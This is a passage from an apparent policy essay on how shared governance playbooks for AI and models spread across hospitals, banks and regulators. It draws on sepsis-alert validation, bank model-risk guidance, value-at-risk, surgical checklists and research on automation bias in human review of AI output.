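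These hospitals shared a component, and many probably also shared the practice of installing it without testing it. The resulting errors mostly affected one patient at a time until the pandemic became a common trigger. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and a different group of colleagues found that the share of patients who set off alerts on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the time the hospitals admitted their first COVID patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many of these patients were very ill. But staff at many hospitals had to handle the surge in the same few weeks, and validating the model on patients from 2019 would not have predicted it.

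Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, while the second is a collection of decision trees trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version, based on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems. Those figures are much higher than Michigan's 0.63, though differences in patients and methods make an exact comparison difficult. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, most alerts were false, and the researchers advised each hospital to run its own test.

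The second version is trained locally, so two hospitals that use it do not run an identical formula, and a mistake at one is somewhat less likely to appear at the other. But a test at one hospital is also less informative about the rest, whereas Michigan's study of the first version was a useful warning to every hospital that had installed it.

### What local validation catches and misses

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) recommends testing a tool in several stages. The hospital first validates it on local data "when applicable", then runs it silently, so that it produces results on live cases but no clinician acts on them. The hospital then runs a small pilot before launching the tool more widely with continued monitoring.

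A hospital that did all this with the first Epic model would very likely have noticed if the model performed badly on its patients. This control is also one of the better things for a whole field to copy, because each hospital would run it on different patients, so copying it does not make their results identical.

Validation can still only detect errors that somebody decided to measure. In the earlier hypothetical, where discharge letters leave out blood thinners, a hospital could test the software on thousands of its own patients and miss the problem because its reviewers count only false statements. The hospital also can't learn from old records what will happen when the patients, the data or the software change.

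Monitoring after launch is supposed to cover such changes, but hospitals have to decide which tools to watch closely. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, and only periodic ones for tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". Hospitals could easily classify the letter-writing software as a documentation tool, even though a patient can die if a letter omits a blood thinner.

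Some adopters have changed this part. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) puts software that drafts notes for patients' records in its highest risk tier, alongside sepsis models. Baker Donelson rates such software as a moderate risk. Both advisers treat it more cautiously than the joint guidance seems to, which is some evidence that gaps in guidance are not always copied. But Kansas hospitals that use the institute's template will now share its judgements instead.

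### Who can afford to test

In a 2023 national survey, about 61% of American hospitals that used AI or predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites these figures. The survey predates the guidance, so the shares may have risen, and it doesn't measure how thorough the tests were.

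The same three legal scholars doubt that smaller hospitals can do what the guidance asks. Nearly two thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small community hospital is more likely to buy a standard product and trust the vendor's assurances. However, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) quotes Joint Commission leaders as saying they designed the certificate for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics.

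Besides lacking money and expertise, small hospitals have too few patients to test a model reliably. Suppose a rural hospital admits 500 people a year and 7% of them develop sepsis, as in Michigan, giving it 35 cases. If the model catches half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Even after a year of careful testing, the hospital would not know whether the model was poor or fairly good. If a fifth of the 35 patients belong to a minority group, it would have only seven cases from which to judge bias.

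Palmieri and colleagues ask whether thousands of hospitals should each be doing this work separately. Hospitals can rely on state licences instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI in the same way. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Biden administration supported this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it out of concern that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

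A central laboratory would have enough data to measure accuracy properly, and one good study before the first Epic model launched could have spared hundreds of hospitals a poor tool. But if the laboratory failed to test for some kind of error, every hospital that relied on the laboratory would miss it. The large differences between sites are another reason to keep some local testing. Laboratories might sensibly measure accuracy while each hospital runs a short silent trial, which could reveal gross failures even at a small hospital.

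### What vendors can tell a hospital

Hospitals that can't run their own validation depend heavily on vendor management. CHAI advises them to list the AI their vendors supply, add AI terms to contracts, demand information about training data and review each vendor once a year. It also offers a standard "model card" on which vendors describe a product, and example contract terms from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente.

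This control should catch known weaknesses. A vendor that has tested its product only in large city hospitals may admit it if a customer asks directly. The Kansas Health Institute tells rural hospitals to ask vendors about this and to record the answer, even if it is "not tested". Recording the answer doesn't close the gap, but it means staff know about it.

However, faults that the vendor has not found will get through, and every customer may receive the same model card. If forty hospitals read that card instead of each testing the tool, they have one chance to discover a problem rather than forty. The playbooks could therefore leave large hospitals with fairly independent checks while small ones all rely on the same card, even though both groups have followed the recommended process.

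Updates are another weak point. A hospital that reviews its vendor every January could run a faulty February update for eleven months. Joint Commission and CHAI partly anticipate this by asking hospitals to set up channels for learning about changes that might call for an extra check. Baker Donelson goes further and recommends contracts that require vendors to announce updates and let hospitals pause a tool or roll it back. A hospital with these terms could wait a week to see whether an update causes problems elsewhere.

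Small hospitals will struggle to get such terms. CHAI lists limited negotiating power among community health centres' problems, and the Kansas guide notes that a hospital may have little room to negotiate when the AI is part of a larger platform. Larger organisations also want more openness from suppliers. HSCC's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) came from a task group that a coalition of healthcare providers, insurers and manufacturers convened to improve transparency about outside suppliers' AI.

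Vendors' accuracy figures can also mislead a small hospital even when they are correct. The Kansas guide warns that developers often calibrate sepsis alerts for the response times of bigger, better-staffed hospitals. If two nurses are covering a rural ward at night, an accurate alert may go unanswered.

Reporting takes far fewer resources than testing. Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to send confidential reports of AI-related safety events to an independent body that can look for patterns. According to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026), the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. A single letter that omits a blood thinner looks like an ordinary slip, but a reader who sees twelve such reports from twelve hospitals would suspect a common cause. Someone still has to notice each omission and report it.

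### How voluntary guidance becomes an expectation

When it announced its partnership with CHAI, the Joint Commission said it would issue guidance for more than 80% of American healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). That figure is the guidance's potential audience. Hospitals remain free to ignore the guidance, but several pressures could make them follow it.

Palmieri and colleagues explain that judges hold hospitals and doctors to a standard of reasonable care, and that guidance from reputable bodies helps define what is reasonable. A doctor sued over an AI error could cite the guidelines to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. A hospital that could not afford the checks would be in a difficult position, though a court might take its limited resources into account. Baker Donelson discusses the partnership under the heading "A New Standard of Care". It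 expects that certified organisations could use the certificate as evidence in litigation, and that those without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny.

Hospitals would find the guidance harder to resist if accreditation required it. Palmieri and colleagues describe accreditation as a precondition for billing insurers, but the Joint Commission had not added the guidance to its accreditation requirements when they wrote. The National Law Review expected the guidance to inform future accreditation. Radiology is already moving in this direction. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the American College of Radiology launched an AI accreditation programme in December 2026 and will start with ten pilot sites in 2027.

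Advisers can also make the wording stricter as they pass it on. The Joint Commission and CHAI wrote that hospitals should address bias "when possible". Eleven months later, the Kansas Health Institute told hospitals that bias assessment "is required for tools used in clinical decision-making" under guidance from the Joint Commission and the federal Medicare agency. A compliance officer in a small Kansas hospital would probably not look up the original guidance. The same controls may spread even further through software, because CHAI expects its partners that sell governance platforms to map their products to the playbooks.

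In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, normative pressure is gradually turning into coercive pressure. This might push hospitals that do no testing to start, which would be a real gain. But a hospital that worries mainly about lawsuits and inspections has more reason to document the listed checks than to look for an unlisted failure. Staff may not even know the rules. Baker Donelson cites a figure that 29% of providers are aware of their organisation's main AI policies.

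### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a precedent for a promising safety playbook that spread under official pressure. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients who had surgery before it was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

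Ontario's hospitals then adopted checklists, and from 2010 the province required them to report publicly how often they complied. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) used administrative health records to compare the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted 30-day death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

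Decoupling is an obvious possible explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but the researchers did not watch operations, and a nurse can tick a box without anyone in the room pausing to talk. The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that the teams had probably not really used the checklist. He also thought three months was too short to change how they worked.

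Ontario may also have had less to gain. In the 2009 study, deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. But complications at those hospitals clearly fell, so a low starting death rate can't easily explain why Ontario's complications stayed the same. Administrative records miss many complications, so the Ontario researchers may have overlooked a real improvement.

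The 2009 study may also have overestimated the effect. It had no control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed. The hospitals had volunteered, local researchers trained the teams, and staff knew someone was recording what they did. The Ontario data rule out anything close to a halving of deaths but are compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth, which would still be worthwhile.

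We can't tell from the studies how much each explanation contributed. The checklist probably helped less in Ontario partly because hospitals copied the form more faithfully than the conversation it was meant to prompt. The same could happen with AI playbooks, and an assessor who questions nurses is more likely to notice it than one who reads policies.

If Ontario's teams merely ticked the boxes, they presumably kept their old habits, and any gaps in those habits still differed between hospitals. A playbook becomes more dangerous when people trust it enough to drop their own checks. In the discharge-letter example, a nurse who used to compare each letter with the drug chart might stop once an official monthly review existed, and nurses at other hospitals might stop for the same reason. Assessors could ask staff which checks they gave up when their hospital adopted the playbook.

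## Bank supervisors' guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors can send in examiners, read a bank's files and order it to change. Banks therefore have much less freedom to ignore guidance than American hospitals, which can still disregard the Joint Commission's guidance on AI. If coercive isomorphism spreads methods of oversight anywhere, it should do so in banking. In 2011 American supervisors told banks in some detail how to manage their models. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a looser version that leaves out generative AI.

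### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

Banks use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, what a bond is worth or how much a trading desk could lose. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model can do harm because it contains errors, or because people use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

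The main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. They need competence, an incentive to object, and enough influence for others to listen.

The agencies also described how banks should validate a model. Validators examine its design and the evidence behind it. They monitor whether staff use it as intended and whether customers or markets have changed. They also compare its estimates with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, this comparison should reveal the error. In general, the validators should be people who neither built the model nor use it, and banks should validate vendors' models in the same way. Banks should review every model at least once a year, keep an inventory of their models, and document each one well enough for someone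 unfamiliar with it to understand it.

Most of the guidance is good advice, but one line gives banks a reason to use similar models. Validators were to make sure that the judgements behind a model were consistent with "published research and with sound industry practice", so a bank with an unusual model had to justify it more than a bank with a typical one.

### How guidance became routine

The agencies wrote SR 11-7 for both banks and supervisors, so a bank could read the criteria its examiner would use. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency later added a booklet on the subject to its examiners' handbook. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017. In 2021 the agencies issued a further statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

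Two details suggest that banks did conform. In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks should keep a model inventory, and by 2026 they described inventories as "common industry practice". In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, probably because some small banks or their examiners had come to believe that it did. The Kansas hospital template similarly turned a recommendation into a requirement.

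This is better evidence of copying than similarity alone, because the order of events is known and the agencies had the power to insist. It still doesn't show how much of the change SR 11-7 caused, since many banks would have wanted an inventory of their models anyway after the losses of 2008. An inventory is also easy to show to an examiner, whereas effective challenge depends on whether a junior analyst is willing to contradict the head of lending. Banks may well have grown more alike in keeping inventories than in practicing effective challenge.

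### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. They expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also apply to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
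| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to size | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally staff with no stake in the model | Experts with "sufficient independence" |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common practice |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

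The agencies also wrote that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or whose poor handling of model risk leads to unsafe practices. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model would therefore have to argue that the model endangers the bank, and could no longer just point to the missing validation.

A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own to reach a goal) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of machine learning, such as decision-tree models that score loan applications, remain covered.

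### Does the footnote create the same gap in every bank?

A bank that lends to small businesses might use a language model to summarize each applicant's accounts. An employee enters figures from the summary into a scoring model, which estimates the risk of default. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the language model. The summaries might leave out guarantees that the applicant has given for another company's debts. If the bank's inventory lists only what the guidance covers, nobody is responsible for testing the summaries, and any other bank that drew up its inventory the same way has the same gap.

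However, a careful validator might find the problem anyway, since the agencies also advise banks to examine the quality of a model's inputs. Under the footnote, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The footnote also probably removed less than it seems to, because SR 11-7 applied only to methods with quantitative output and so arguably didn't cover a chatbot that writes summaries. The agencies did say in 2011 that more qualitative methods needed "a rigorous control process", which is a bit stronger than the "appropriate governance and controls" of 2026.

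Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure such systems operate safely. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

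Looser guidance could also make banks' practices more varied, which would reduce the risk of correlated failures. The agencies say repeatedly that a practice that suits one bank may be wrong for another. A bank that has to design its own controls for AI agents may think of a test that no official would have listed.

But this effect would probably be small, because a bank that is unsure what to do and has no official template can copy a competitor's or buy one from a consultancy. Mimetic pressure would then replace coercive pressure, and banks might end up just as alike. Some banks may also respond to weaker guidance by doing nothing, which would make them similar to each other, though different from the banks that test their AI.

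The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It seems not to have appeared by early December. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include a September request for comment, but it concerns proposed guidance on third-party risk.

### New playbooks for examiners

By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top American regulators were questioning banks about advanced models by October. Their questions included whether banks use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank that expects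 these questions will prepare answers, whatever the legal status of the guidance.

Examiners have since received written frameworks as well. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence.

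The OCC's framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, so national banks went less than seven months without official guidance on them. The OCC (2026) lists sixteen components, including permitted uses, human review, vendors, testing and recovery from failures. It advises examiners to look at what could go wrong and how much the system can do on its own, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

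This is a real improvement for the loan summaries. An examiner who asks what happens if a summary is wrong could lead the bank to test for omissions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks but shows them what examiners may consider. Law firms will presumably turn such lists into checklists for their clients, and many banks could then all overlook whatever the OCC left out. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, which would let it correct an omission for all of them. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, which a human reviewed and approved.

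The frameworks are less suited to finding failures that banks have in common. Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, but only within that bank. The OCC adds that its framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk. Forty banks could each satisfy their examiners while overlooking the same weakness. Someone would have to compare the examinations to notice it, and supervisors are among the few who can.

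### The Bank of England's account of shared weaknesses

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, describes how an error could spread without any bank being careless by ordinary standards. In its scenario, many firms build their credit models on the same open-source components or data. An unknown error in these leads them all to underestimate the same risk, so they lend too much, at too low an interest rate, to the same kind of borrower. When the borrowers default, several important banks lose money at the same time. They cut lending to everyone else, and a loss of confidence may spread the trouble to banks whose models never had the error.

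The example involves a shared component, but the committee's general warning is about shared practices, specifically common weaknesses in how firms manage models and data. About half of the firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. Those firms would struggle to find an error in a vendor's model, even if each had a different vendor.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of people from banks, technology companies and universities, went further in February 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said that speed, autonomy and common dependencies can lead to correlated failures between firms "even where the underlying AI models differ". They also worried about vendors that change their products at short notice. These were informed opinions, and the members cited no incidents or measurements. Their reasoning relies partly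 on shared infrastructure, so it only partly supports the idea that shared practices can cause correlated failures.

Members also raised the concern that a kill switch for a faulty system could stop payments that depend on it. If many banks copied the rule "switch it off when in doubt", a false alarm could do more damage than the fault the switch is meant to stop.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that the Bank was working on simulations with foreign counterparts. They want to find out when AI trading agents would herd, meaning follow one another or make the same trades, and whether different objectives would prevent it. The Bank has not yet reported results. Breeden also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk,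 but that this could change quickly.

Britain also has rules for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, financial regulators can oversee the services it provides to banks. The rules date from November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and was still gathering evidence. The Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Designation could make a shared vendor more reliable, but it would do little to stop banks with different vendors from skipping the same test.

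### Do AI traders herd?

Experiments on herding need a situation in which following the crowd is clearly a mistake. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. The first trader's hint says 100, so they value the share at 70 and buy. A market maker who understands this raises the price to 70. The second trader's hint says 0, which cancels the first trader's hint, so they should value the share at 50 and sell. If they ignore their hint and copy the first trader, they pay 70 for a share worth 50 to them.

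In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave large language models tasks of this type and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier laboratory studies. The models chose rationally more often than the people did and relied mostly on their private information rather than on what others had done. This suggests that AI advice could reduce bubbles in which people buy because everyone else is buying.

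The same study also produced herding in some versions of the task, where earlier trades carry so much information that a rational trader should follow them. Explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead the models to do so. Instructions are part of a deployment playbook, so firms that copy each other's prompts might also copy the tendency to herd.

The experiment is less reassuring about correlated failures, because each trader gets a separate hint. In a real market, a hundred funds might use the same model to read the same news. If their readings were independent and each was right 70% of the time, a majority of the funds would almost never be wrong at once, but if they all relied on a single reading, all hundred would be wrong 30% of the time. This would happen without any fund imitating another, and each might be acting rationally on its beliefs. Using different models would help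 only to the extent that they made different mistakes.

### Value-at-risk before 2008

Bank supervisors have approved a common way of measuring risk before, and much of the industry used it. That measure, value-at-risk (VaR), is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. JPMorgan published its method and data in 1994 as RiskMetrics, which made the measure easy to copy. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading risks, if their supervisors approved.

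Critics argued that value-at-risk (VaR) limits could make banks sell at the same time. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares whose price typically moves by 1%, or $1 million, a day. If returns follow a normal distribution, the one-day VaR at 99% is 2.33 times that amount, or $2.33 million. Suppose this is also the bank's limit. If volatility doubles, so does VaR, and the bank must sell half its shares to get back under the limit. Other banks with the same shares and the same rule sell too. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises VaR again and forces more sales. The rule can therefore increase losses at all the banks, even though it would protect a bank that used it alone.

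How quickly a bank reacts depends on how it estimates volatility. Suppose 240 calm days with moves of 1% are followed by ten days with moves of 3%. A bank that gives each of the 250 days equal weight estimates volatility at about 1.15% and has to sell 13% of its shares. The RiskMetrics method gives recent days much more weight, with each day counting 6% less than the day after it. A bank using this method estimates volatility at about 2.2% and has to sell 54%. If half the banks used each method, the first wave of sales would be much smaller than if all of them used RiskMetrics, even if neither method were better than the other.

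The official capital rule was slower than the fast method. Banks had to use the equivalent of at least a year of data and hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's VaR and at least three times its average over the last 60 trading days. If VaR doubled overnight and stayed there, the requirement would have risen by only 17% after ten days. Supervisors could raise the multiple from three to four when losses exceeded VaR too often, which would have made a crisis worse. But banks' own limits were probably a stronger reason for sudden sales than the rule.

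Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014) that financial intermediaries borrowed less relative to their equity when their measured VaR was higher. This fits the account of forced selling. But lenders also demanded more collateral and withdrew funding during the crisis, so banks would have had to sell assets even without VaR.

*Estimating Bank Trading Risk* (2006), by James O'Brien and Jeremy Berkowitz, uses the daily trading revenues of six large American dealer banks to examine whether their trading positions were similar. The banks' exposures to market movements differed, except for their exposures to interest rates. Approved VaR models had evidently not led these banks to hold the same portfolios. However, the data predate the crisis, and banks with different portfolios in normal times can still sell the same liquid assets in a panic.

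The evidence that banks' VaR models missed the same risk is stronger than the evidence that VaR set off a chain of sales. Models based on a few calm years gave little warning of how far mortgage securities could fall, and the fall in American house prices then exposed many banks at once. The Bank of England cites the collective mispricing of risk before 2008 as an example of the mechanism it describes. But investors also trusted the same credit ratings, and bankers earned bonuses for taking the risk, so it is hard to say how much of the mispricing came from the models. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR charge based on a year of severe market stress. That made banks hold more capital before a crisis, although a bank could still be unprepared for a kind of loss that no past year contained.

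## The rule that a person must review the AI's decision

Human review is one of the sixteen components of the OCC's framework for bank examiners, and the rule that a person must check an AI's output is common far beyond banking. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that it is "quickly becoming the default answer" in American government, and finds it in both the White House's AI policy framework and new state legislation. The rule is easy to copy because it fits in one sentence and needs no engineers. It works only if reviewers notice the AI's mistakes, and researchers have tested fairly often whether they do.

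### Green's 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 official policies, such as laws and government guidance, on the part people should play when an algorithm informs a public decision. Green grouped them by the role they give people. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Europe's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human input.

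Rules that require human review all assume that people can tell when the algorithm is wrong and will overrule it in the right cases. Green compared this assumption with research on how people use an algorithm's advice and found little support for it. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click a button. Officials with discretion often defer to the algorithm, and when they overrule it, they are frequently wrong. Requirements for "meaningful" input address these problems, but Green found that the usual ways of meeting them, such as explaining the algorithm's output, had not reliably made people better at spotting its errors.

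Green's second objection is that the rule makes faulty algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can defend a poor tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and when something goes wrong the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the vendor or the managers who bought it.

This is good evidence that many policymakers relied on the same doubtful assumption. But Green didn't measure how reviewers performed at the agencies these policies cover, so some of those reviewers may have done better than the research suggests.

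### Article 14 and two playbooks

The EU's AI Act applies the same control to high-risk systems, including AI for hiring and credit assessment. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

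Article 14 could also spread the same review procedure across firms, because it lets a provider build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The vendor of a hiring tool could therefore write the review procedure for every employer that buys the tool.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough. They argue that the Act puts most of the duty on providers, although over-reliance also depends on the setting in which people use the system. They want the technical standards under the Act to draw on research about how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

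No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. Companies that want to prepare can already borrow from the *Human oversight guideline* that Spain's AI supervisor has published on the article.

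Playbooks for AI agents differ in how reliable they assume human review to be. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in companies, requires the deployer either to measure how often human review succeeds or to disclose the success rate it assumes. The framework then reports on the agent and its reviewers as one system, including the reviewers' workload.

By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked the user to approve every command and every change to a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A default setting works like a playbook that a firm adopts by doing nothing. Firms also copy it more exactly than they would a written policy, because their developers all see the same approval request.

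### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can cause harm when people act on wrong advice or when they overlook a problem that the system failed to flag. A doctor who signs a discharge letter without noticing that the blood thinner is missing makes the second kind of mistake. Most experiments measure only how often people act on wrong advice.

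An older study, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

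AI training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors only affected the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who did was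 probably larger.

A much bigger experiment shows which errors reviewers miss. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every error. Workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When the error broke one of the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31%, although those rules were printed at the bottom of each screen.

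Beck and colleagues also required some workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a clinically relevant threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. They were wrong to switch in 38 of these cases, about 7% of all assessments, and right in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct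 AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

The setting probably explains some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Expertise alone isn't enough to prevent the bias, given how badly the radiologists did. But the pathologists had made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them.

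So the rule does not have the same weakness everywhere. "A person must review the output" can apply to a pathologist who misjudges one sample in fourteen because of the AI, or to an online worker who misses two thirds of the harder errors. Firms that copy only the wording of the rule may end up with very different controls. Their controls will probably be similar if they also copy the screen, the workload and the order of the steps.

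### Where human review helped

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and a second AI system each rated whether statements written by an AI were true. Combining the two sets of ratings according to the second AI's confidence gave more accurate results than either the people or that AI alone.

Help from an AI also made the people themselves more accurate. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Unlike in ordinary review, people had to reach their own conclusion, and their ratings could count for more where the AI was unsure.

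Even well-designed human review has limited benefit if people and AI fail on the same items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of items. Always choosing correctly between them would therefore gain at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, and simply combining their judgements gained 0.4. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks and found considerable room for improvement in principle, but the combinations they tried added little on average. People with AI assistance also corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose.

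That last result is easy to miss in a pilot. A firm that measures only accuracy would conclude that its reviewers had improved, even though they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what the rule relies on them to do.

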